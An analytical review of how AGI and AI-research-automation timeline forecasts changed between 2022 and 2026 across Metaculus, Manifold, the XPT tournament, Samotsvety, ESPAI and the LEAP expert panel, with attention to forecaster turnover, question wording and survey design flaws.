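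The usual explanation for the fall is the run of AI models that appeared in spring 2022. Google published PaLM, a large language model, OpenAI published the image generator DALL-E 2, and DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could chat, caption pictures and play Atari games. Leong's note, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where readers disagreed about whether the timing fits. One saw an inverted V in a chart of forecasts for the first general AI system, with the turn around December 2021, too early for any of these models to have caused it. Another thought the data were too noisy to identify the month, since some forecasts made in early 2022 gave later dates than those made in late 2021.

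The dated readings mostly support the spring explanation. The forecast date for weakly general AI fell from 2047 to 2042 before the models appeared, then by another 14 years afterwards. The forecast date for the first general AI system was still 2057 in early spring. Later that year, an XPT team whose notes Hadshar quotes put it at 2042 and said it had dropped by 15 years "in recent months". The main weakness in this check is that The Decoder dates its earlier readings only as "about a year ago".

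One forecaster's account suggests how Gato could move the date so far. This person had predicted 2034 when the community predicted 2042. Their main doubt was whether any laboratory would bother to combine language tasks and video games in one system, as the question requires. Gato did something very close to that, and they moved to 2026. Much of this eight-year update was about how likely someone was to build a system that met the question's requirements, so not all of it was a change of mind about when AI will do people's work.

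A second Metaculus question, opened in July 2020, helps check how surprising these months were. It asked users to predict the AGI date that the site's top forecasters would give on 1 July 2022. It must refer to the easier AGI question, because the harder one did not exist yet. When forecasting closed on 26 April 2022, the median answer was May 2035, and the middle half of the distribution ran from May 2031 to October 2040. The result on 1 July was June 2030. PaLM and DALL-E 2 were public by 26 April, but Gato came out in May, so the gap is consistent with Gato having a large effect of its own. However, only 81 people took part, and some of them may not have revisited their answers for months.

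### Did forecasters change their minds, or did the forecasters change?

About 60 people joined the question on weakly general AI within a few days in April 2022, after the new models set off alarmed discussion on AI risk forums. Over a month, the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354.

By a rough calculation, this influx alone could have produced the drop from 2042 to 2036, but only if practically every newcomer expected an early date. Suppose all 70 newcomers chose dates earlier than the old median. The new median would be the 177th forecast, and with 70 newcomers' forecasts before it, it would fall at about the 107th of the original 284, or the 38th percentile. If the original forecasts were spread out in roughly the same proportions as in later copies, that percentile would have been around 2035. If a quarter of the newcomers had chosen late dates, the effect would have been about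 half as large. The site gives newer forecasts extra weight, so the influx would matter more than it does in this unweighted calculation.

Over a longer period, turnover among forecasters is harder to dismiss as an explanation for changes in the median. The Decoder counted 747 forecasters on the question in spring 2023, so more than 60% of them had arrived since the count of 284, enough that they could determine the median by themselves.

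There is some evidence that existing users changed their forecasts too. The forecaster who reacted to Gato is one example. The June 2030 result is better evidence because it came from "top forecasters", and people who had just opened an account had no track record to qualify them for that group. But it doesn't show what those people had forecast in 2021. The direction of the change in 2022 is clear, but working out how much of it came from people changing their minds would require individual forecast histories, with the 2021 users separated from everyone who joined later.

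Forecasters also influence one another. The person who moved to 2026 said they deferred somewhat to the community, and some XPT teams cited the Metaculus median as a reason for their own shorter timelines. A few hundred forecasts that partly follow a displayed median contain less independent information than a few hundred survey answers.

Turnover among forecasters matters much less after mid-2025. From July 2025 to October 2026, the number of people who had ever forecast weakly general AI rose from 1,663 to about 1,800, and the number for the first general AI system rose from 1,741 to about 1,900. So few new forecasters can't explain moves of a year or two unless the platform weighted them very heavily.

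### The drift in 2025

The forecast date for the first general AI system moved back 28 months, from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 in January 2026, so the expected wait grew from six and a half years to nearly eight. Meanwhile, at least one broad measure of AI capabilities, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines some 40 benchmarks, had been rising two to three times as fast since September 2024 as before (Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*).

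In his earlier episode, Wiblin attributes the pessimism of late 2025 mainly to disappointment with reasoning models. Companies had trained them on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. Many people hoped the skill would carry over to untidy tasks such as organising an event, but it mostly didn't. Analysts also came to believe that much of the improvement came from letting models reason for longer, which is expensive to repeat. Impressive demonstrations led to less change in workplaces than people expected, and there was little visible progress on models that keep learning after training.

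Two further arguments were about research automation itself. The first was that automating software engineering might just move the bottleneck to other parts of AI research. The second was that improvements get harder to find as a field advances, so AI that writes nearly all of a company's code might only keep research going at its old speed. The AI Futures Project had left this second factor out of its model, and including it moved the group's forecast dates one to two years later.

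Wiblin said he wasn't confident that this account was right, and by July 2026 he had partly withdrawn the point about thinking time, after an analysis by the research organisation Redwood Research found that AI systems still cost around 3% as much as a person doing the same task, even as the tasks became longer. His account plausibly describes the mood in the industry, but it fits the Metaculus questions less well, because neither list of tests includes organising an event or running a research programme.

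Robotics can't explain the drift toward later dates that the two questions share, because the easier question, on weakly general AI, has no robotics test. Its date still moved about five months later between mid-July and the end of October 2025. The date for the first general AI system, the harder question, moved 11 months later between August and October. That question includes a model-car test, which language models do little to bring closer, so robotics may account for some of the difference between the two.

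The next nine months fit the robotics explanation even worse. From October 2025 to July 2026, the date for the first general AI system moved eight months earlier while the date for weakly general AI moved ten months later. Over the year to July 2026, weakly general AI was always about two years away:

- 18 July 2025: 1.8 years
- 30 October 2025: 2.0 years
- 20 June 2026: 2.0 years
- 26 July 2026: 2.1 years

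The forecast date had also been "a little over two years" away when Leong wrote in March 2023. One would expect the date to stay equally far away if forecasters were waiting for a feat that nobody had much reason to attempt. Exploring all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, doesn't gain a company customers. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, one trader gave that game and the demand for a "unified system" as reasons for betting against.

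The original question text doesn't require an official demonstration. A confident and credible statement from the developers is enough, and the question's author and two AI experts settle disputes by majority vote. The condition on training data could be a real obstacle, though. The system must pass the SAT mathematics section with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, and a model trained on much of the public web has probably seen more than that. Better models wouldn't help with this condition, and a company would have to disclose details about its training data to show that it had met it. The explanation that nobody is trying to pass the tests therefore seems more plausible for weakly general AI than for the first general AI system, whose forecast date did respond in 2026.

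### Forecasts that nobody updated

Metaculus has thousands of questions, and keeping up with even a few hundred takes a lot of time, so old forecasts stay in the pool. A forecast of 2026 that someone made in 2023 and never updated keeps the median closer to 2026. The median moves later when people revise these forecasts or when the site's weighting reduces their influence. Part of the drift towards later dates in 2025 could therefore be a delayed correction of forecasts from spring 2023, when the median for weakly general AI was January 2026 and that date still seemed far away.

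In the October 2026 copy, Metaculus shows a lower quartile of 23 September 2026 for weakly general AI, so a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed, although the question was still open. The rules set the resolution date at the first public description of a system that is later judged to qualify. A forecaster could reasonably believe that an existing model meets the criteria and that the judges will eventually backdate the answer, so the past dates are not clear evidence of neglect.

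The change in that quartile supports the second reading, at least in part. The quartile was 11 November 2026 in the June copy and about seven weeks earlier in the October copy. Forecasts that nobody updated would have kept the same dates, although a change in their weights could also have moved the quartile. Users also commented on the question more often, adding 65 comments in the four months between the June and October copies, compared with 52 in the nearly eight months before that.

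Between July and October 2026, the median date for weakly general AI moved almost a year earlier, and the median for the first general AI system moved about two years earlier. The later half of the distribution moved most: the upper quartile for the first general AI system went from June 2041, as of June, to October 2036. Forecasters who had expected a long wait, or those who replaced them in the weighted median, evidently now expect a much shorter one. GPT-6 Astra appeared during this interval, but two readings three months apart aren't enough to attribute the change to one release.

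Metaculus forecasters were slow to react to the coding agents of late 2025. Wiblin says programmers' opinions reversed within weeks in December, after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. The Metaculus date for the first general AI system was at its latest in January 2026, then moved earlier unevenly. By July it was 13 months earlier, a shift close to the one year Wiblin said he had cut from his own timeline.

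### What wording does to the date

One reader of Leong's post about the fall to "two years" asked why anyone was still forecasting weakly general AI when GPT-4 already seemed to exceed it. Another replied that the forecasting question was only about the tests it listed.

Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters selected for their performance on Metaculus and other platforms, gave a later date than Metaculus under a different definition of general AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the team's combined forecast in January 2023 had a median of around 2043. The Metaculus date for the first general AI system was then between 2040, its value in October 2022, and 2033, its value in March 2023. Samotsvety's definition required AI to pass a Turing test against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts. The gap could come from the definition,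 the selection of forecasters, or both.

### Questions closer to research automation, and prediction markets

One Metaculus series bears indirectly on research automation. Forecasters estimate how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, a gap that would probably be short if AI systems could take over AI research. The median was 32.8 months on 30 October 2025 and 28.1 months on 26 October 2026. The middle half of the distribution stayed wide, spanning about 9 to 135 months on the first date and about 8 to 117 on the second. Only 357 people had answered by the second date. A fall of under five months in such a wide distribution is very weak evidence that forecasters expect faster automated research.

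The answers also conflict with the main series. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. A year earlier, the same calculation gave July 2030, almost three years before the general AI median at the time. A LessWrong reader noticed the problem in 2023 and argued that, under the criteria, superintelligence can't come before general AI. A small mismatch would be unremarkable, because medians don't add up exactly and different people answer each question. A gap of almost three years is harder to explain this way, and suggests that some forecasters expect the tests for the first general AI system to add delays that don't depend on how capable AI is.

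Manifold, where people trade with play money, has a market that copies the Metaculus question on the first general AI system. Its expected year was 2036.04 on 7 April 2025 and 2036.38 on 18 April 2026, about four months later. The expected year is an average over outcomes up to 2100, so the possibility of a very late arrival pulls it beyond the median, and it isn't directly comparable with the Metaculus date. Both forecasts moved later over roughly the same period. But the Manifold market had only 23 traders at both readings, so its small change may just reflect a lack of trading.

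## How did tournament forecasters and expert panels move?

Tournaments and panels have produced many long-range AI forecasts since 2022, but few come from the same people answering the same question twice. The main exception is LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated panel survey, in which 264 experts and superforecasters slightly raised their expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060 in the XPT, the institute's 2022 tournament, and 2047 in LEAP in 2026. Different people answered different questions in the two, so the 13-year gap doesn't measure a change of opinion.

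### Superforecasters on the eve of ChatGPT

XPT participants made their last revisions on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Hadshar counts 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecaster and expert counts may be swapped, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk.

Participants revised their forecasts and written arguments over four stages. The organisers wanted to reward accuracy but could not wait until 2100 to award prizes. For dates after 2030, they therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored highest. They also awarded prizes for good written arguments.

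Reciprocal scoring assumes that people who can predict an informed group's answer are also good at judging the question itself. Hadshar cites evidence that high scorers are more accurate on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether this extends to forecasts decades ahead. In the XPT, superforecasters scored higher than experts and were more sceptical of fast progress. Their scores are a weaker reason to trust their scepticism than they might seem, because their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

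One XPT question asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. The table shows each group's median probability.

| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI domain experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The 9% figure is the median answer of only five AI experts. Because that group was small, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* also reports a figure for all experts, including specialists in nuclear and biological risk. Drawing a straight line between the 2050 and 2100 figures puts the 50% point at about 2077 for superforecasters and 2055 for AI experts. The groups disagreed much more about the next three decades than about the century as a whole.

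A second question, on the date of "advanced AI", used the same tests as Metaculus's question on the first general AI system. Superforecasters gave a 25% chance by 2048 and 50% by 2060. The Metaculus median on the day the XPT closed was 2040. Because the tests were the same, the 20-year gap must come from who answered and how the organisers collected and combined the answers, not from the wording. Only about a third of the superforecasters answered the AGI questions, so the XPT figure has its own selection problem.

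In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%. This time AGI meant that cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour, or had transformed the world to a comparable degree. Superforecasters apparently thought that a system could pass the Metaculus tests and still be far from replacing human workers. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, superforecasters gave "transformative AI" a 3.8% chance by 2070 and experts gave it 16%. Transformative AI was defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous annual record by more than 15%.

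The superforecasters' own forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress implied a higher figure. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model uses such inputs to estimate when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. With the superforecasters' medians, it gives a chance of about 35% by 2070, roughly nine times their direct answer. They may have rejected the model's assumption that enough computing power is all that is needed. Some of the arguments that Hadshar collected from the teams fit this explanation. Sceptics wrote that bigger models might stop bringing predictable improvements, so new breakthroughs would be necessary, and that past forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record. Others replied that recent progress had been impressive and faster than predicted.

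Over months of discussion, the superforecasters' forecasts converged while the AI experts' diverged. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that on the Bostrom question, the standard deviation of superforecasters' median estimates fell by 42% during the tournament, while that of the AI experts rose by 207%. On the date of advanced AI, the spread fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among AI experts. There were so few AI experts that one person changing their mind could account for much of the increase. The superforecasters' convergence is harder to dismiss, but they may have converged because they shared evidence or because they deferred to one another.

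### Samotsvety's revision

Samotsvety, the small team of successful forecasters whose median of about 2043 appeared in the previous section, published AGI forecasts in 2022. In January 2023, the team revised them to put AGI considerably earlier, with about a 28% chance by 2030. Samotsvety is one of the few groups with a record of accuracy that published forecasts both before and after the release of ChatGPT.

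Only three months before Samotsvety's 28% forecast, XPT superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. ChatGPT probably doesn't explain most of the difference. Samotsvety used its own definition of AGI, and its members had probably thought more about AI and knew more about it than the typical superforecaster. The XPT had more participants and rewarded them for accuracy, at least as measured by reciprocal scoring. Samotsvety's change between 2022 and 2023 is better evidence of an update than its distance from the XPT, but only thirteen people contributed to its forecasts of AI risk, so a change of one or two contributors can noticeably move the result.

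*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that every group of forecasters it reviewed has shortened its estimates in recent years, and that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable. Samotsvety's record supports the first conclusion, but the XPT can't support it because its participants stopped updating their forecasts before ChatGPT was released.

### What forecasters said would change their minds

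The 8% and 20% chances of a threefold acceleration in AI progress, mentioned earlier, come from a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters that METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran in the summer of 2025. The participants also estimated how likely the acceleration would be if AI systems reached various milestones in AI research by 2027. These conditional estimates show how much they expected to change their forecasts if the milestones were reached.

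The acceleration question was about effective compute. Growth in effective compute from an older model to a better one is the factor by which developers would have had to increase computing power to match the newer model's performance with the older model's algorithms. If developers train a model with twice the computing power and use algorithms that need half as much for the same result, effective compute grows fourfold. Benchmarks can't directly compare models of very different ability, so the definition uses a hypothetical panel of experts who judge when two models have the same economic value.

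Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. To meet that threshold, a year's worth of progress at the earlier average rate would have to take four months. The annual growth factor would have to be the cube of its earlier average, so if effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

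The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' median was 8%. Both groups thought that a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up.

If AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects, the medians would be 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. The gap between the groups shrinks from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because superforecasters change their forecasts. METR concludes that this milestone would resolve most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration.

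The reason the experts hardly moved is less clear. They may already have expected AI to reach the milestone, so reaching it would tell them little. Or they may have thought that success on month-long projects would not by itself make AI progress three times as fast. Their answer to another question partly supports the second explanation. The pilot's experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters were much more sceptical even then. The experts therefore seem to see an important difference between AI that can complete a research project and AI that can take over a researcher's job.

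Neither group thought high scores on RE-Bench would be very informative. RE-Bench is METR's set of machine-learning research tasks that take a person about a day. Many participants already expected AI to exceed human performance on it by 2027, and evidence that a forecaster expects can't change their forecast much. If someone is 90% sure that AI will reach a given score and gives acceleration an 8% chance, learning that AI has reached that score should raise the chance of acceleration to at most 8.9% (8% divided by 0.9). One participant also objected that RE-Bench seems to leave out novelty and open-ended planning, which matter a lot in research.

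A few different answers could noticeably change a median of eight or ten people, and METR warns that participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. All the experts had experience forecasting AI trends, but only five had a relevant higher degree or research experience in machine learning, so they were not typical AI researchers. The pilot is more useful for showing which evidence forecasters consider important than for its probabilities.

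### A panel that answers every month

LEAP began in June 2025 with 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute plans to run it for three years, according to *Introducing LEAP*. The experts include highly cited AI scientists and technical staff at leading AI companies. In the first three waves, they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, about three times as long as ESPAI is meant to take.

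As earlier sections noted, researcher surveys may reach too few people in industry. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* offers some reassurance, since it reports small and rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. However, LEAP's industry professionals are a broader group than staff at the leading AI companies.

The differences between individuals are much larger. The median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter below 30%. Across the questions that let forecasters express uncertainty, disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51% of the total variation, and each forecaster's own uncertainty for the other 49%. The panel's median can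 therefore shift only slightly even when individual forecasts move a lot in both directions.

The fourth wave ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 and covered AI research and development. The organisers wanted to test the idea that AI-driven improvements in AI development could lead to an explosion in capabilities. However, the main results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concern indirect measures, including coding benchmark scores, hiring, company valuations and data centres, and do not include a date for research automation.

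The median expert expected the value of top AI companies per employee to rise from $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040. That is growth of about 7% a year until 2030 and about 5% a year after that. If AI companies replaced most of their researchers with AI and kept growing, value per employee would probably rise much faster. But a fall in share prices could hide the change, and some panelists thought AI valuations were a bubble.

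Another question was when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by the end of 2032. The public's median date was 2031 and the superforecasters' was 2033. Such a company would presumably have automated most of its work, possibly including research, but it could also rely on contractors or own a single valuable asset.

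The panel expected little change in the hiring of junior staff. People with up to a year of experience made up 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. For 2040, the median forecast was 7.8% among experts and 10% among superforecasters. Some panelists thought AI would keep the share low, while others cited the wider economy, so the forecast is only weak evidence about whether AI will do the work of senior researchers.

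### The AGI dates of 2026

The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that:

- can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job
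- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour

AI research is mainly non-physical, so this kind of AGI would be able to do most of an AI researcher's work. Research automation could come much earlier than this AGI, because the definition also covers lawyers, accountants and every other office job. It could also come slightly later, if the remaining 10% of research tasks proved to be the hardest.

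Expert and superforecaster panelists both gave a median probability of 80% that a majority of LEAP members would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that this happened, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

These dates are earlier than ordinary medians because they leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't reach agreement this century. For a person whose answers matched the expert medians, the overall chance of agreement by 2050 would be 40%, half of 80%. The overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures, so the ordinary median would be around 2057.

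The LEAP superforecasters' median of 2047 is 13 years earlier than the 2060 that XPT superforecasters gave in October 2022, but this gap can't show how far superforecasters moved after ChatGPT, and it isn't safe evidence even of the direction. The XPT date was not conditional on AI arriving this century, and it required a robot to assemble a model car. Both differences would make the LEAP date earlier even if nobody had changed their mind. Other differences would make it later, since outperforming skilled professionals in every office job, as LEAP requires, is probably much harder than passing XPT's four tests. The two projects recruited superforecasters from the same pool, so some people may have taken part in both, but the published medians are for different groups.

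Superforecasters seem to have become more bullish relative to experts while LEAP was running. In the 2025 waves, they expected slightly less progress overall than experts did. By the spring of 2026, their AGI date was three years earlier than the experts', and they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. But the 2026 questions were new, so the apparent shift could come from the difference in topics.

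### The same people, nine months apart

In the eighth wave, the institute also repeated a question from the first wave, which it had run between June and August 2025. Panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture, while level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists divided their probability among the levels, and the institute calculated an average level for each group.

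| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The 264 experts and superforecasters in this comparison completed both waves, so new members can't have caused the change. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that returning to the same people may help separate genuine updating from noise. Dropout could still have affected the result, since 264 is only about two-thirds of the number of experts and superforecasters LEAP started with, and those who left might have updated differently.

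An increase of 0.20 would result if every expert moved 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. Most experts (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. Some of these changes are probably noise, because people seldom give exactly the same answer to a difficult question twice. If noise were equally likely to push forecasts up or down, it would account for about as many large rises as large falls, and only the remaining 4% or so would be large genuine increases.

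The change is easier to see in the level each person thought most likely. Among matched experts, the share who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice shifted from "technology of the decade" in 2025, at 38%, to "technology of the century" in 2026, at 43%. Superforecasters started lower than the experts and closed about half of the gap over the nine months.

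This is the cleanest measurement of updating in the tournaments or panels, but it is a poor proxy for research automation. A forecaster could decide that AI will spread through the economy faster without expecting it to do research alone. Another could move their forecast for research automation several years earlier and still expect AI to be a "technology of the century" in 2040, because that level allows for great change.

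### Predicting the panel instead of the future

The 2025 LEAP question closest to research automation is also LEAP's most disputed. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can automate basic research tasks, but scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories. In the rapid scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. Panelists then predicted what share of LEAP members would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average prediction was 28% for the slow scenario and, as reported earlier, 23% for the rapid one.

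In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the forum writer titotal calculates how far such a prediction can differ from a panelist's own probability of rapid progress. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel has a 90% chance of recognising it if it happens and a 20% chance of mistakenly choosing "rapid" if it doesn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or 36%.

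LEAP asked for a share of panelists, which adds another complication. If 90% of members would choose "rapid" in a fast world and 20% in a slower one, the average expected share is again 36%, but the most likely share is 20%. The scoring rule determines which of the two a panelist should report. The discrepancy is even larger for the published figure of 23%. Under the same assumptions about the panel, a person who expected that share would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

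titotal doubts that many people made such calculations in the middle of a long survey, and thinks that a lot of them simply gave their own probability of rapid progress. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted to having misread the question in this way. The 23% is therefore probably a mixture of answers to different questions, and correcting the text of the report can't separate them.

The institute corrected its wording but defended the question, because anyone can count the panel's votes even if people disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's leaders, also argued that asking a stubborn forecaster what their peers will say is useful because it separates the forecaster's own views from the group's. He added that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings because several pieces of evidence supported each one.

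titotal accepted that the rest of the report didn't depend on this question, but replied that one number can't reveal both what a person expects from AI and how far they trust the panel. A better survey would ask for the probability of each scenario and then add a separate question that the institute could score. This seems right, and the cost would be small. The defence gives a good reason for including a prediction about the panel, but not for leaving out the direct question.

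Another critic objected that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Respondents who expected less had no lower option, and the descriptions may have made fast progress seem normal. A LEAP co-author replied that the "best matching" wording lets the slow scenario cover even slower worlds, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. If panelists disagree that much about what AI can do now, two people who choose the same scenario may be forecasting different amounts of progress.

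The 2026 question about AGI avoids part of the problem because forecasters estimate the probability that a majority of the panel will agree, instead of the size of the vote. It still depends on the panel's judgement, as the XPT question depended on Bostrom's. The median of 2050 is a forecast of when most panel members will accept that AGI exists, which could be some years after a system first meets the definition.

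Two later waves used the slow and rapid scenarios as conditions, so panelists didn't have to predict a vote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the wave of May and June 2026, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the wave of June and July. Neither report includes a repeated question, so neither shows how forecasts changed. If AI could match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical work by 2030, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and gave only a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. A forecaster with these views could expect research automation within a few years and still give a low probability to the 15% jump in world output that the XPT survey called transformative.

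## Who moved first and furthest, and which events moved them?

Metaculus users moved first. Their median date for weakly general AI became almost 14 years earlier between early spring and mid-June 2022, while AI researchers' date for human-level machines had hardly changed by that summer. Who moved furthest depends on whether the change is measured in years or as a percentage of the time previously expected to remain.

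It is harder to say which events caused the moves. The evidence is strongest for the AI models of spring 2022, but it covers only Metaculus users. ChatGPT and GPT-4 together probably moved researchers, but the survey data can't separate their effects. GPT-5 seems to have made some forecasters expect research automation later. The agentic coding tools of late 2025 changed the minds of a few people who published their reasons, but it is much less clear that they changed any crowd forecast.

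### The groups on one scale

The table compares the first usable forecast from 2022 onwards with the latest one. The rows for Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, both members of the AI Futures Project, show a single revision in April 2026, so both waits are measured from that month.

| Group and question | First reading | Last reading | Median year moved earlier by | Time remaining | Years earlier per calendar year | Same people? |
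|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, HLMI | Summer 2022: 2060 | December 2024: 2042 | 18 years | 38 → 18 years (−53%) | 7 | No |
| ESPAI, FAOL | Summer 2022: 2164 | December 2024: 2098 | 66 years | 142 → 74 years (−48%) | 27 | No |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Early spring 2022: October 2042 | October 2026: September 2027 | 15 years | 20.5 → 0.9 years (−96%) | 3 | No |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Early spring 2022: mid-2057 | October 2026: November 2030 | 27 years | 35 → 4 years (−89%) | 6 | No |
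| Kokotajlo, automated coder | Before April 2026: late 2029 | April 2026: mid-2028 | about 1.5 years | 3.6 → 2.2 years (−39%) | One revision | Yes, one person |
| Lifland, automated coder | Before April 2026: early 2032 | April 2026: mid-2030 | over 1.5 years | 5.9 → 4.2 years (−29%) | One revision | Yes, one person |
| LEAP experts, impact of AI by 2040 | Summer 2025: level 7.86 | Spring 2026: level 8.06 | No date | No date | No date | Yes |
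| LEAP superforecasters, same question | Summer 2025: level 7.50 | Spring 2026: level 7.89 | No date | No date | No date | Yes |

In the first row, the wait for HLMI fell by 20 years, 18 because the forecast date moved earlier and 2 because time passed. The pace was about 11 years per calendar year between the first two rounds and about 4 between the last two.

These annual rates depend heavily on the starting point. A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* fitted a straight line to the forecasts for the first general AI system and found that the predicted date moved 5.5 years earlier per calendar year. Using only forecasts made since the start of 2022, the commenter got a rate of 16 years. Extending each line until the predicted date matched the date of the forecast gave general AI in October 2025 for the first line and on 31 October 2023 for the second. Another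 commenter thought the data could also fit a steep drop in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat stretch, and warned that the choice of model can predetermine the conclusion.

### First and furthest

The blog post *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) records the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI on several days in 2022. On 19 June the median was January 2029. ESPAI's 2022 round, in which the HLMI date barely moved, had opened a week earlier. The two groups had seen the same papers and demonstrations by then.

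Metaculus users clearly moved first, but that doesn't show they were quicker to understand what was happening. Their forecast was about a list of tests that includes a chat and an Atari game, so a single network that can both chat and play Atari games is direct evidence about it. Such a network is much weaker evidence about when machines will do every human task better and more cheaply.

Nobody knows when superforecasters as a group first changed their forecasts, because XPT participants gave their only published dates in October 2022 and LEAP didn't start until 2025. The Samotsvety team had changed its forecasts by January 2023.

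Measured in years, the largest shift in the table is in ESPAI's forecast for the automation of all occupations, which moved 66 years earlier. The size of that shift mostly reflects how far away the date was to begin with. Metaculus users cut the expected wait by a larger percentage on both of their questions, but over a period almost two years longer.

A fairer comparison covers the same period for both groups. On 3 July 2022, Metaculus users forecast weakly general AI for March 2029. The December 2024 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gives 11 December 2026. That is only 2.3 years earlier, whereas researchers' date for HLMI moved 18 years earlier. But Metaculus users' expected wait fell by 71%, from 6.7 years to 2.0, while researchers' expected wait for HLMI fell by 53%.

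Almost all of the shift in the forecast date for weakly general AI came before ChatGPT's release or within days of it. On 9 December 2022, nine days after the release, the median forecast was 30 October 2027. On 26 October 2026, according to Metaculus, it was 3 September 2027, only eight weeks earlier, although it had moved earlier and then later in between. The wait had shrunk from almost five years to ten months, mostly because nearly four years had passed.

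### Comparisons that the definitions rule out

80,000 Hours compares the years by which each group gives AGI a 25% chance: 2027 for Metaculus users, about 2029 for Samotsvety, about 2032 for published researchers and 2047 for the XPT superforecasters. However, the forecasts date from between 2022 and 2025, and 80,000 Hours treats the definitions used by Metaculus, the XPT and Samotsvety as the same, although Samotsvety used its own definition with a much harder Turing test.

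Sources disagree about how difficult the XPT question is. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* places it between the two Metaculus questions, because it contains some but not all of the criteria for the first general AI system. If that is right, superforecasters in October 2022 were answering an easier question than Metaculus users were, yet gave a date 20 years later than theirs. The two groups would then disagree by more than the 20-year gap suggests.

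Several other comparisons fail for similar reasons:

- Subtracting a Metaculus date from an HLMI date doesn't show which group is more optimistic, because HLMI includes every physical task.
- The XPT's 2060 and LEAP's 2047 don't measure a change among superforecasters.
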